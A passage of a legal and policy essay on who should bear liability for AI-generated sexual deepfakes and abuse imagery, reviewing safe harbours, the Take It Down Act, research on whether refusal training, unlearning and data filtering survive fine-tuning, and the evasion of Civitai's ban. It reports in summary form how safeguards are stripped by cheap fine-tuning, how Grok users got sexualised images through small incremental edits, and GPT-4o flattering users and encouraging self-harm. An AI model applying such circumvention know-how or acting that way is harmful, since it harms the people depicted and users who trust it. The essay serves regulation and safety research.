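Safe harbours that depend on knowledge are also hard to apply because software often reviews content that no employee sees. Meta said in *Bouck* that an automated system had reviewed the advertisements. Judge Seeborg found this "confounding" and refused to let Meta plead ignorance merely because it had given the job to software. Goldman criticises this as a superficial answer to the hard question of when what a machine detects counts as the company's knowledge. His criticism is fair for filters that produce thousands of doubtful alerts. But if a classifier has labelled a picture as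 probable child abuse material and the system publishes it anyway, the company shouldn't benefit from having arranged that no person reads the labels.

### When the host runs the model

"Storage" doesn't seem to accurately describe what Hugging Face does when it runs a model for visitors in a Space. American courts have let services keep section 512 protection while converting uploaded videos to other formats and streaming them, because those steps give people access to what a user uploaded. But an image model gives the visitor a picture that nobody uploaded. The same objection applies under Article 6, which protects the storage of information that users provide.

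Section 230 may give Hugging Face more protection. Hugging Face can argue that the Space's author provided the model, the visitor provided the request, and the site only supplied computing power. This argument is better than xAI's because Hugging Face didn't train the model or choose how it responds. A court might well accept it under the material-contribution test, particularly if the court followed the ruling on Google's app store. The argument would be weaker for a Space that the host built itself, or for a generator where the host chose the available models and charged for each picture.

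If courts do accept the argument, immunity would protect a company even though it can see each request and switch the application off. That would be a poor result, but it would follow from a statute written for message boards. A legislature could fix it by protecting hosts that only store a model and requiring reasonable safeguards from those that run it for the public.

### Crimes, 48-hour removal and data protection

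Section 230 has never protected anyone from federal criminal law. If a company knowingly distributed child sexual abuse material, the Justice Department could prosecute it whether a person or a model made the images. Victims who sue for damages are less certain to succeed, because courts have often applied the immunity to civil claims, even over conduct that is also a federal crime. But the immunity defence has sometimes failed. Goldman's *A Roundup of Recent Section 230 Decisions Involving Sex Abuse or CSAM* reports that, in a class action over child abuse videos on Pornhub, a judge in Alabama refused to dismiss the case or rule for the site before trial, and in May 2025 a new judge denied the site permission to appeal early.

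The Take It Down Act further limits the practical value of immunity. It makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images, including realistic AI-generated ones, without consent. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process, and the Federal Trade Commission can now act against those that don't remove reported images within 48 hours. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. Section 230 seems unlikely to override the removal duty, because a later, more specific Act of Congress normally prevails over an earlier, general one.

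The Act's removal duty has gaps for AI. It covers images published on a platform that mainly carries users' content, so it doesn't reach a picture that a chatbot makes for one person in private. It also covers only the images themselves. A woman who finds an adapter that generates her likeness on a hosting site could demand the removal of the nude sample pictures on its page, but as the Act is worded, the host could leave the adapter up. Unlike copyright law, the Act gives uploaders no procedure for objecting, so a platform facing a short deadline may remove lawful pictures to be safe.

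The Digital Services Act's risk duties, which are at issue in the European Commission's case against X, apply to very large platforms and search engines even when Article 6 protects them from liability for a particular file. The Commission used the Act in this way in 2026, when it sent requests to app stores and search services about undressing apps. Such a request isn't a finding that a company broke the law, but it can make the company explain why these apps keep appearing. Smaller model hosts face much less scrutiny because the duties start at 45 million monthly users in the EU.

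Data protection law could affect smaller hosts more. In the *Russmedia* case, an anonymous user of a Romanian classified advertising site posted a false advertisement offering a woman's sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. Under the usual safe harbour rules, removing it that quickly would have been enough to protect the site from liability.

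On 2 December 2025 the EU's highest court held that an advertising site couldn't escape its data protection duties by relying on the older EU safe harbour, which the Digital Services Act has replaced with very similar rules. The site shared responsibility for the personal data in a user's advertisement because it published advertisements for its own commercial purposes. Before publishing sensitive data, such as information about someone's sex life, it had to check that the advertiser was the person shown or had that person's explicit consent, and otherwise refuse the advertisement. The court added that complying with data protection law doesn't amount to general monitoring.

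An adapter that makes sexual pictures of a named woman is arguably sensitive personal data too, and *Russmedia* would then require its host to ask for her consent before publishing it. Hawkins and colleagues recommend a similar check for models of real people. It is uncertain how far the ruling extends beyond classified advertisements, and a non-profit archive could argue that it has no commercial purpose of its own. A wide reading would also make it hard to upload anything about another person anonymously, including lawful criticism of a politician. But a host that charges for memberships and promotes likeness adapters is similar enough to the Romanian site that it would be unwise for the host to wait for complaints.

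## Do safeguards built into a model survive fine-tuning?

Once somebody has downloaded a model, no takedown notice or filter on the provider's servers can stop them from using it, so any remaining protection has to be in the weights. In the invented cost comparison, the case for treating an open-weight model before release depended on the share of prohibited images the treatment stopped. Nobody seems to have measured that share for a real model. Researchers usually measure tamper resistance instead, which is how much effort someone with the weights needs to undo a safeguard.

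### Four layers of protection

A provider can filter most prohibited material out of the training data so that the model doesn't learn to produce it. It can train the finished model to refuse certain requests, or try to remove an ability the model already has, which researchers call unlearning. It can also put separate filters around the model to check requests and outputs.

| Layer | If the provider keeps the weights | If somebody else holds the weights |
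|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | The ability is weak or missing for every user | Lasts until further training adds the ability |
| Trained refusal | Stops most ordinary requests, though some users find wording that gets past it | Further training can remove it cheaply |
| Unlearning | Suppresses the ability, sometimes along with related ones | Further training usually brings the ability back, though some methods slow this down |
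| Separate filters | Check every request, and the provider can update them | The holder can switch them off |

Bengio and colleagues, in the *International AI Safety Report*, rate separate filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, although some attacks get through. These filters lose the most effectiveness when someone else gets the model's weights, because that person can switch them off, as with Stable Diffusion's filter. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a review of the field, still think releasing such filters with a model can be very valuable. That seems right, because most application builders don't want to make prohibited content and would otherwise have to build a filter themselves.

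### Why refusal training is shallow

Developers teach a language model to refuse by showing it examples of good answers and having people rate its responses. By then the model has already acquired most of its knowledge and skills, so refusal training mainly affects whether it uses them for a particular request. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes earlier research that calls the typical effect of fine-tuning a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. Anyone who wants to undo the training only has to remove the wrapper, which is easier than teaching a model abilities it never had.

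In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common test of tamper resistance, because researchers had been measuring their own defences in different ways. They applied it to 21 open-weight language models, five of which had extra defences. They looked for each model's weakest point, but counted only changes that left the model with at least 90 per cent of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, since a model that agrees to everything but answers incoherently is of little use to a criminal. Refusal broke down in every one of the 21 models.

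A builder who fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose, such as answering questions about insurance, may also weaken its refusals without noticing. The builder therefore shouldn't assume that the provider's safety test results still apply to the new version.

### Unlearning

Unlearning goes further than refusal, because the developer trains the model to be bad at the unwanted task while keeping its performance on others. An image model asked for a nude might then produce a clothed figure or meaningless noise.

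So far, safeguards built into a model mostly do not survive fine-tuning for long. Casper and colleagues report that developers of safeguards often say their models resist fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other teams test the safeguards, even the best last only several hundred steps. A step is one round of adjusting the model's weights, based on a small batch of examples. Safeguards that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. A regulator should therefore be wary of a figure that comes only from the people who designed the safeguard.

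Unlearning methods for image models are also hard to compare because researchers test them on different data with different measures and settings, according to *eval-unlearn* (2026). Even within one experiment, the choice of measure can change the conclusion. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary unlearning with a more resistant version on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The original model scored 42 on an automatic measure of explicit content. Ordinary unlearning cut this to 11, but 100 steps of further training raised it to 44. The resistant version started at 5 and reached 40 after 300 steps, so it only delayed the return of explicit content.

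The original model scored 71 on a second measure, of unsafe images. After 300 steps, the ordinary version had reached 58 and the resistant one 44, so neither had fully recovered. Both defences appear to have failed if only the first measure is considered, but the resistant version looks fairly useful on the second.

Kamachee and colleagues point to a more durable method, from *GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025). The method alternates between two kinds of training. One makes the model worse at drawing the unwanted concept and replaces its internal representation of that concept with noise. The other trains the model on safe images so that it can still draw them. When the researchers later fine-tuned the treated model on explicit images, it still produced noise or failed pictures after 2,500 steps. It could also still learn a harmless new subject.

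This result is promising, but the evidence for it is thin. Abdalla and colleagues used an old model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and a few dozen explicit images. For the 2,500-step result, they show example pictures but don't count how often the defence held. The method was less durable with artistic styles, completely blocking Van Gogh's for only about 600 steps. After that the model began to reproduce the training pictures, though it still couldn't apply the style to a new subject such as a cat. The researchers say that the method doesn't guarantee full immunity and that future techniques might get around it.

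They also treated only one concept at a time. That may be enough for nudity, which can be handled as a single concept, but copyright covers an enormous number of characters and pictures. A provider could perhaps make a model unlearn a few dozen famous superheroes, but not every protected work. Unlearning a character would also make it unavailable to people who have a licence to use it.

### Why an ability never learned costs more to add

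Filtering the training data avoids the problem with wrappers because the model learns much less that fine-tuning could uncover. Someone who wants the missing ability has to find suitable examples and train the model on them. Models acquire most of their core knowledge during original training, and developers have found it hard to remove afterwards.

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering by training several language models from scratch on text from which they had removed different amounts of biology. The models had the same design, with 6.9 billion weights, and each was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers wanted to keep out knowledge that could help somebody make a biological weapon, and they measured how much of it each model had by using questions on related but harmless knowledge.

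The filter used a list of keywords to pick out suspicious documents. In one version, a classifier then checked some of these documents and put back the ones that seemed harmless. The strictest version removed 8 to 9 per cent of all documents. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model.

The filtered models did much worse on the target subject and about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated ones. They also substantially resisted further training on biology for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times what the existing defences added after training could withstand. Training on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back either, but it quickly disabled another defence that the researchers had applied to a finished model.

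A filtered model could still answer a question if the user supplied a passage containing the answer. Adding a defence that disrupts how the model processes the subject prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped someone who could both retrain the model and supply the facts.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the passage could read it themselves, so the model may add little. That reasoning doesn't apply to intimate images, because a man with a photograph of his clothed colleague can't get a nude picture of her from the photograph alone. An image editor might have a similar gap, since the user supplies the photograph, but the experiment covered only text.

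### How much more it costs

Ten thousand steps amount to 305 million tokens, only about 0.06 per cent of the models' original training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the filtering would cost less than $100 in computing. They assume that anyone trying this already has suitable data, which may not be true, and note that some people would lack the technical skill.

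Maiwald and colleagues ran their own experiments on models that learn patterns in proteins instead of sentences. They trained models of several sizes on data filtered to exclude viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viruses while largely preserving their performance on other tasks, and the effect grew with model size. But restoring the lost performance cost only about $80 for the largest model and less for the smaller ones. The researchers conclude that filtering is moderately effective but not durable against someone with modest computing resources and the relevant data.

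Safeguards might be harder to undo if developers did more than filter. Casper and colleagues suggested that defences might last longer if developers applied them during the original training instead of afterwards. In November, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried this in *DETER*, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered medical documents out of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then measured how much medical text the model had to be trained on before it could predict medical papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered text.

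For the largest model, which has about a billion weights, this took 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone and 0.15 million when unlearning was added at the end. After suppression throughout training, it took 2.09 million, about 20 times the figure for filtering. The advantage was only threefold in the smallest model, so suppression seems to work better as models grow. The largest model lost little general ability but became somewhat worse at biology, the nearest subject that the researchers wanted to keep.

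Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about a ten-thousandth of the text the model was originally trained on, and far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, which used filtering alone. The likely reason is that the experiments used different tests. Learning to predict the wording of medical papers is probably easier than learning to answer hard questions about biology. A law that required resistance to a certain number of steps or tokens would therefore mean little unless it also specified the test.

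### Does filtering work for pictures?

The best evidence for filtering concerns written knowledge, and it may not fully apply to sexual images. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Virology is a large body of facts that are hard to infer from other training data. A model trained without nudes still learns a lot about skin, poses and swimwear, so fine-tuning probably has less to add.

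Image models can also combine things they have learned separately, so removing known abuse material isn't enough. Thorn and All Tech Is Human therefore recommend keeping pictures of children out of any dataset that includes adult sexual content.

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested whether removing pictures of children from the training data stops models producing such material. For legal and ethical reasons, they checked whether the filtered models could produce an innocent kind of picture of a child instead. The best of more than 20 automatic detection methods found 94 per cent of the children. At that rate, millions of pictures of children would remain in the datasets of billions of images that companies commonly use. They concluded that current filtering of this kind gives limited protection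 to closed models and none to open-weight ones. Filtering also made the models worse at producing lawful pictures related to children, such as playgrounds.

This is strong evidence against relying only on removing images of children from the training data. It is less informative about removing sexual content, which would also help to protect adults. Creţu and colleagues chose to filter out children partly because "sexually explicit conduct" is hard to define and therefore hard to filter well. Stability AI tried to filter out sexual content anyway, and people have used the resulting model long enough to provide some evidence from outside the laboratory.

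### Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 on Civitai

Stability AI released version 2 of Stable Diffusion in November 2022, three months after version 1. It had filtered adult content out of version 2's training data. Kamachee and colleagues used three search terms to look for explicit images on Civitai made with each version. They also searched the site for models people had adapted from each version. The last row of this table isn't in their paper but follows from the two rows above it.

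| On Civitai | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 1 divided by version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image results for explicit search terms | Over 179,345 | 128 | Over 1,401 |
| Explicit models | 37,075 | 186 | 199 |
| Explicit models for each other model | 0.49 | 0.20 | 2.5 |
| Other models (calculated) | About 75,700 | About 930 | 81 |

The counts of explicit images and models overstate the effect of filtering, because people also used version 2 much less for everything else. Dividing version 1's 37,075 explicit models by 0.49, the ratio of explicit to other models, gives about 75,700 other models. The same calculation for version 2, 186 divided by 0.20, gives 930. This 81-fold gap in other models accounts for most of the 199-fold gap in explicit models and leaves a factor of about 2.5. If people had adapted version 2 for explicit content at the same rate as version 1, Civitai would have had about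 456 explicit models for it instead of 186.

The filter could explain more of the difference in explicit images. If the number of explicit images had been proportional to the number of other models, version 2 would have had about 2,200 results, but it had 128, which is 17 times fewer. The comparison is rough because a popular model may attract more images per adaptation. The real gap is probably larger, because Civitai stopped counting one of the searches for version 1 at 100,000 results.

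The filter may also have caused some of the difference in popularity. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit user who said that people abandoned version 2 because it couldn't make explicit content. If many people left for that reason, dividing by popularity hides part of the filter's effect. But users also complained that version 2 was poor at celebrities and artists, which a filter for adult content doesn't obviously explain. The filter's effect on the number of explicit models is probably between 2.5-fold and 199-fold, and these figures can't narrow that range much.

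Either way, the protection was incomplete. The 186 explicit models show that people adapted version 2 to make explicit images, and Creţu and colleagues cite research in which version 2 models produced them. People who gave up on version 2 could also keep using version 1, so the comparison can't show whether the total number of explicit images fell.

### When the provider does the fine-tuning

When a provider fine-tunes a closed model for a business, the customer sends the examples and the new version stays on the provider's computers. The provider can therefore inspect the examples before training and refuse the job. It can also limit what the training changes, test the new version, and repair any weakened safeguards. Its separate filters can keep checking requests to the new version. Hossain and colleagues explain that defences applied during or after fine-tuning require someone to control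 the process, and nobody does once the weights are public.

Inspecting training data doesn't catch everything. Customers can disguise harmful data, and there is still no reliable way to detect this. The data may also be harmless in itself, such as thirty ordinary photographs of one woman, so the provider would have to ask for evidence that she agreed to their use.

But the provider of a closed model can correct its mistakes. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model with more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote their review. It is therefore reasonable to give the provider of a closed model a continuing duty to check customized versions and fix those that fail.

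### What the law could reasonably require

With enough data and training, people can undo the safeguards in any open-weight model. Casper and colleagues therefore think developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous", and they aren't sure even this is possible. A safeguard that withstands thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes more work and tens of dollars more to remove, and nobody knows how much the need to collect suitable data hinders people.

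Bengio and colleagues are also cautious, because they are unsure how well these safeguards work against real attacks. But they say that filtering can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added later. That figure seems to come from *Deep Ignorance*, so it isn't independent confirmation. Stephen Casper is an author of *Deep Ignorance*, *TamperBench*, the review and the study of Civitai, and helped to write the *International AI Safety Report*. These works include plenty of results unfavourable to the defences, but a regulator would benefit from more evidence from other groups.

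A law that required permanent safeguards would effectively ban publishing weights, because no provider could comply. A more reasonable law would require providers to show, before release, that their safeguards make prohibited content substantially harder to get from the model. For sexual images, a provider could combine filtered training data, further training and separate filters, as Black Forest Labs does. The law shouldn't prescribe a particular unlearning method yet, because the most promising results come from small or old models.

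The test before release matters most, because the provider can't recall the weights afterwards. People who didn't design the safeguard should try to remove it in several ways, since a defence that withstands one kind of change can fail against another. They should report how much money, time and skill the attempt took, rather than only the number of training steps. A step can involve very different amounts of work in different models, so 2,500 steps on an image model and 10,000 on a language model aren't comparable. They should also report how the safeguard affects lawful uses.

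Few developers report such tests. None of the ten video developers in the survey by Kamachee and colleagues did, and Casper and colleagues knew of tests for only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss. OpenAI reported that versions of gpt-oss fine-tuned for harm stayed below its thresholds for high capability. A large company can therefore run these tests before a release, though a small developer might need an outside laboratory.

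Where the law prevents a direct test for sexual images of children, testers could use an innocent stand-in, as Creţu and colleagues did.

A regulator should judge the provider by the methods available when the provider released the model. If researchers find a better defence a year later, the provider can't add it to copies that people have already downloaded, but the regulator can expect it in the next version.

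The test results would also help to divide responsibility when somebody alters a model. Bengio and colleagues describe this division as currently unclear. The provider should share the blame if a stranger can undo a safeguard in an afternoon for a few dollars, because it has done little to prevent the harm. If removing the safeguard takes weeks of skilled work, most of the responsibility belongs to the person who removed it. Courts could use the same measurements to interpret the phrase "significant technical modification", which matters for the European Union's ban.

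## Is a barrier that can be avoided worth its cost?

Even a safeguard that takes weeks to remove has no effect on models that people have already downloaded, such as Stable Diffusion 1 and Alibaba's Wan. Opponents of new duties on providers and hosts conclude that these would burden only the companies that obey them, because anyone who wants a prohibited picture can use an older model or a less careful host. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument.

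They reply that many offenders won't go to much trouble, especially since a substantial fraction are teenagers. A boy who would press an "undress" button in a phone app might not spend an evening installing an image model to get the same picture. The charity Thorn surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). Two per cent admitted making a fake nude of somebody, and most of them had learned about the tools from app stores, search engines or social media, according to Thorn's *1 in 8 teens know someone targeted by deepfake nudes*. If they are typical, companies could block the usual routes to these tools without changing the models. But 2 per cent of 1,200 is only about 24 people, and others may not have admitted it. One in five teenagers thought it was legal to make such images of someone else, so removing the apps from app stores may also correct that mistake.

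### What happened when the barriers fell

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) lists four steps that making and sharing a fake nude used to take: finding a capable tool, uploading a photograph of the victim, generating the image in private and posting it elsewhere. On X, a user could do all of this by replying to a woman's post, because her photograph was already there and Grok published its answer in the same thread.

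The surge in sexualised images around New Year, and the drop after X limited the feature to paying users, fit the idea that people make more of these images when it is easier. But other factors may also explain the changes. Musk's own post had advertised the feature, and some users may have moved to Grok's separate app, where outsiders couldn't count the images.

Some users also got past X's new barriers. Fontana and colleagues sampled 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026, more than a month after X announced its ban on revealing pictures of real people. Grok produced an image in about 50,000 of them. Roughly 1,500 of those conversations, or 3 per cent, led to a sexualised image of a real person without consent, and private individuals made up nearly a quarter of the targets. Users often obtained these images by asking for small changes, such as slightly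 more revealing clothes.

### Civitai's ban on likeness models

In May 2025, Civitai banned models made to reproduce real people. It cited new laws and pressure from its payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. 404 Media later reported that the site had deleted at least 50,000 such models. A survey of 221,304 files on the site in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) found only 33,804, probably because it was done earlier.

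Users had started saving the models before the deadline. Hundreds of people joined a channel on the chat service Discord to share copies, and some used software to move files to Hugging Face in batches. By July, over 5,000 models had reappeared there under names such as "LORA" or "Test model". Nobody could find them by searching Hugging Face for an actress's name, but the archivists had built a separate website where visitors could look up a deleted model, see sample pictures and follow a link to the copy.

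About a tenth of the deleted models had therefore come back within about two months. The ban may have been less successful than this low share implies, because the archivists may have saved the most popular models first, in which case a tenth of the files could satisfy much more than a tenth of the demand. The archivists were also still working when 404 Media counted.

It is less clear how long the copies lasted, and nobody seems to have tracked all 5,000. They were still up more than a week after 404 Media exposed them, and Hugging Face removed only some of those that Transformer then reported. Kamachee and colleagues write that some stayed up for nearly five months despite requests to remove them. Transformer reports almost the same duration for a single model, which must have been uploaded around February 2025, before Civitai's ban. That model had disappeared by June 2026, but Transformer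 found that Hugging Face still hosted many similar ones.

Civitai's own ban was also incomplete. Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn* notes that people could still find deepfake requests and responses to them on the site in early 2026. By then adapters mattered less, because an image editor like Grok can make a deepfake from one photograph. The ban probably made likeness models harder for casual visitors to find, but there is no good evidence on whether fewer people became victims.

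A new US regulation may not have helped much either. Fontana and colleagues cite Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026), who studied three forums where people make these images and found that the regulation did not suppress activity there.

### What enforcement against piracy achieved

Kamachee and colleagues support their reply with research on online piracy. They report that removing links to pirated works from search results raises legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent, citing a memo that Michael Smith, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank.

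Both ends of that range seem to come from one study of e-books. In *Can Private Copyright Protection Be Effective?*, Reimers (2016) estimated that sales rose by more than 14 per cent when publishers hired a company to protect particular titles. The company had links removed from search results and also made websites take down the files, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of removing the links. Most of the gain came from stopping casual infringement rather than professional piracy, as we would expect from the argument about casual offenders.

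British research is more useful here because it compares a small removal with larger ones. In 2012 British courts ordered internet providers to block The Pirate Bay, then the country's most popular piracy site. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) compared heavy users of the site with people who had used it little or not at all. The heavy users moved to other pirate sites or used a VPN, a service that can get around such blocks, and legal viewing didn't rise.

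Courts ordered blocks on 19 more sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014. This time piracy fell, and affected users made 7 to 12 per cent more visits to legal subscription sites. The pirated films were all still online, but people appear to have given up because finding another site and learning to use it had become too much work.

Results elsewhere are mixed. *From Bootleg to Binge* (Danaher, Hersh and Smith, 2025) reports that after Brazilian police closed the country's most visited piracy site in 2015, its users visited similar pirate sites 20 per cent more and Netflix 6 per cent more. Men were more likely to find another pirate site, while women were more likely to cut down on piracy, which is discouraging if most people who make fake nudes are men. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* reports that blocking 174 sites in Brazil in 2021 raised visits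 to paid streaming by 5.2 per cent but also sent people to unblocked pirate sites. Two rounds of blocking in India raised legal visits by 8.1 and 3.1 per cent without that side effect. Smith also worked on the British study, and the film industry's trade association gives unrestricted funding to the research group behind *From Bootleg to Binge*.

On this evidence, Civitai's ban looked a lot like the block on The Pirate Bay, because Hugging Face stayed open. The restrictions became somewhat more like the later rounds of blocking when Tensor.Art, another popular host, temporarily restricted pornographic and celebrity models too. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that makers of such models were running out of easy places to put them. A duty on all the large hosts would therefore probably achieve much more than pressure on one.

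### When one image is enough

A film pirate who is blocked can subscribe to Netflix, but a man who wants a nude picture of his colleague has no legal service to turn to. Studies of legal sales can't show whether the lack of an alternative makes him give up more readily or try harder.

The harm from fake nudes also adds up differently from the harm from piracy. If a barrier prevents a tenth of the illegal downloads of a film, the studio avoids roughly a tenth of its losses from them. But once a girl's whole class has seen one fake nude of her, preventing a second helps her much less than preventing the first would have. To spare her completely, the barrier has to stop everyone who wants to target her.

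Suppose, for illustration, that a barrier makes 40 per cent of would-be offenders give up, independently of one another. If one classmate wants to target a girl, she has a 40 per cent chance of escaping altogether. If three do, her chance falls to about 6 per cent (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). For a film star with thousands of would-be offenders, it is practically zero, although she might still face fewer pictures. Barriers are therefore more valuable to private people with one impulsive acquaintance than to celebrities.

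An offender who gives up on making the picture can still ask somebody else. On 4chan's Adult Requests board, people post photographs and volunteers make sexual images from them. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) examines 41 days of posts from early 2026 and identifies 24,105 sexual images and videos as AI-made. About 56 per cent depicted people who weren't celebrities. The exact figures are uncertain because they come largely from automatic classifiers. A small group of producers kept the board going and taught newcomers, and the most prolific made 780 items. A boy who can't install a model can get his picture from one of them, but he has to find the board, post a photograph of a girl he knows and wait for a stranger to make it. Some boys will do that, but surely fewer than would make the picture themselves if it were easy.

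Barriers also seem less useful than policing against organised groups that exchange sexual images of children, because one skilled member can supply the rest and members already advise each other on avoiding detection. But some of the demand for these images looks casual, since Bouchaud and Semenzin found requests that targeted minors even in ordinary-looking image editors. A blackmailer who expects to be paid has more reason to put up with trouble than a bored teenager. The piracy studies apply most closely to copyright infringement, because an owner's losses depend mostly on how many people infringe.

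### What lawful users lose

Civitai's restrictions spread well beyond images of real people. Under pressure from payment companies, the site also banned depictions of incest and several fetishes, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Much of that material is distasteful to most people but lawful in many countries when it depicts imaginary adults. Unlike pressure from a payment company, a statute could at least define what it forbids and provide for appeals.

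A ban on every model that reproduces a real person's likeness can also restrict satire. Two of the models that users copied to Hugging Face reproduced the likeness of Vladimir Putin, whom people might well want to mock. The ban would remove those along with the far more numerous models of actresses. A narrower ban on sexual models would spare the Putin models, but a host would then have to judge each model's purpose.

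Companies also disagree about what counts as explicit. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) compared Civitai's own ratings with OpenAI's moderation filter on about 4,700 "bounties" (paid requests for models or pictures) that included images. The two disagreed on 23 per cent of them, or 16 per cent if Civitai's "R" rating, which covers partial nudity, is treated as acceptable. Artists who draw nudes and doctors who need pictures of rashes are most likely to run into trouble in this middle range. It is plausible that filters refuse such people, but nobody seems to have counted how often.

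The same study shows that model refusals can hinder research. Ghosh and colleagues wanted to use an OpenAI model to sort the bounties by theme, but OpenAI's models consistently refused prompts that contained extremely explicit images. For bounties rated explicit, the researchers could submit only the titles and descriptions. They confirmed 24 deepfake requests among these bounties and 299 among the others, and they may have missed some that only the images would have revealed. Fontana and colleagues used an open-weight model on their own computers to identify abusive images from Grok. Researchers would lose this kind of option if only closed models remained. But a law against generating intimate images doesn't have to stop models from classifying them.

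A safety test costs about the same whether a model has a thousand users or ten million, so small developers pay more per user. Public laboratories could help by testing small developers' models at a low price.

Blocking a whole internet address is riskier and much less precise than deleting a single file, such as an adapter, because one address can serve many unrelated websites. Italy's Piracy Shield system blocks addresses quickly to protect live football broadcasts. *An Italian case study* (2025), published by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, examines the collateral damage and notes that the public can't see the full list of blocks.

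### Do restrictions on open weights make people less safe?

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restricting access to open-weight models can undermine safety. If governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to unapproved tools, smuggled chips and providers outside Western regulation. The authorities would then see less of what people do, and misuse might not fall as much as that visibility does.

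Gomes also worries that losing open weights would leave most countries dependent on a few foreign companies, because they can't train leading models themselves. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of them offer the chips that AI needs. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing performance in large AI clusters.

That concern about dependence is persuasive, but the evidence that restrictions merely displace misuse is weaker, at least for prohibited images. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Both show that some people evade restrictions, but neither measures how many gave up. An organisation where one employee in a thousand breaks the rule counts towards the 69 per cent just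 as much as one where everybody does. The behaviour of smugglers with millions at stake is also weak evidence of how a teenager would behave.

Gomes makes a fairer point that closed models can also be tampered with. Researchers undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, using ten examples and less than $0.20. But OpenAI could see the fine-tuning job and refuse similar ones in future.

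Most of the duties proposed for providers and hosts don't restrict access to weights in the way Gomes fears. A provider that filters pornography out of its training data can still publish the model, and a host that deletes an adapter for nude pictures of an actress leaves the general model available to a ministry in Nairobi. Gomes even supports tests before release and liability for some platforms. The paradox is a better argument against a duty so strict that only closed providers could meet it. Leaving only closed providers wouldn't necessarily protect victims either, since Grok is a closed model.

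As an alternative, Gomes proposes controls built into AI chips, overseen by an international body somewhat like the one for nuclear energy. As Gomes acknowledges, this would do little about the graphics cards people already own. Monitoring what people run at home would also intrude on far more lawful users than a website filter does.

### Counting victims before and after a removal

To settle the dispute, researchers would do better to count new victims than deleted models, because a few surviving models can produce any number of pictures. In a survey of over 16,000 people in 10 countries, cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2.2 per cent said that someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. In Thorn's survey, 6 per cent of teenagers said they had been victims of deepfake nudes. Both figures seem to include anyone who has ever been a victim, so they would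 barely fall even if the abuse stopped. A useful survey would ask about the past year, and researchers would repeat it after a major removal.

They could then use the method of the British piracy study and compare places where many people had used the removed tool with places where few had. If the number of new victims fell more in the first group, the barrier probably prevented harm. If it didn't, the offenders had probably found a substitute.

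Such a survey would have to be large. If 1 per cent of people become victims each year and a removal cuts this by a quarter, detecting the change with a simple before-and-after comparison would take about 22,000 people in each round, by the usual statistical standards. Comparing places would take more. Researchers could use smaller samples in schools, where the rate may be higher.

Reports to the police or helplines would be cheaper but harder to interpret, because publicity about a removal may encourage more victims to come forward. Many victims tell nobody. In Thorn's research, 62 per cent of young people who hadn't been victims said they would tell a parent, but only 34 per cent of victims had.

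Civitai's ban still allows an easier, partial test. Wagner and Cetinic have a list of the deleted models with their digital fingerprints, which 404 Media used to find the copies. Researchers could compare how often people downloaded the originals and the copies. If the copies were nearly as popular, lawmakers would have little reason to put a duty on one host without also covering its competitors.

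## How the European Union's 2026 ban divides the duty

Lawmakers can divide the duty by requiring each party to take the precautions its position allows, for as long as it has enough control to take them. A company that runs a closed model would have to keep checking requests, because it receives all of them. A company that publishes weights would take most of its precautions before release, and anyone who later removed the safeguards would be responsible for the altered version. This is fairer than holding people responsible for things they can't see or change, but a company might escape some duties by giving up control.

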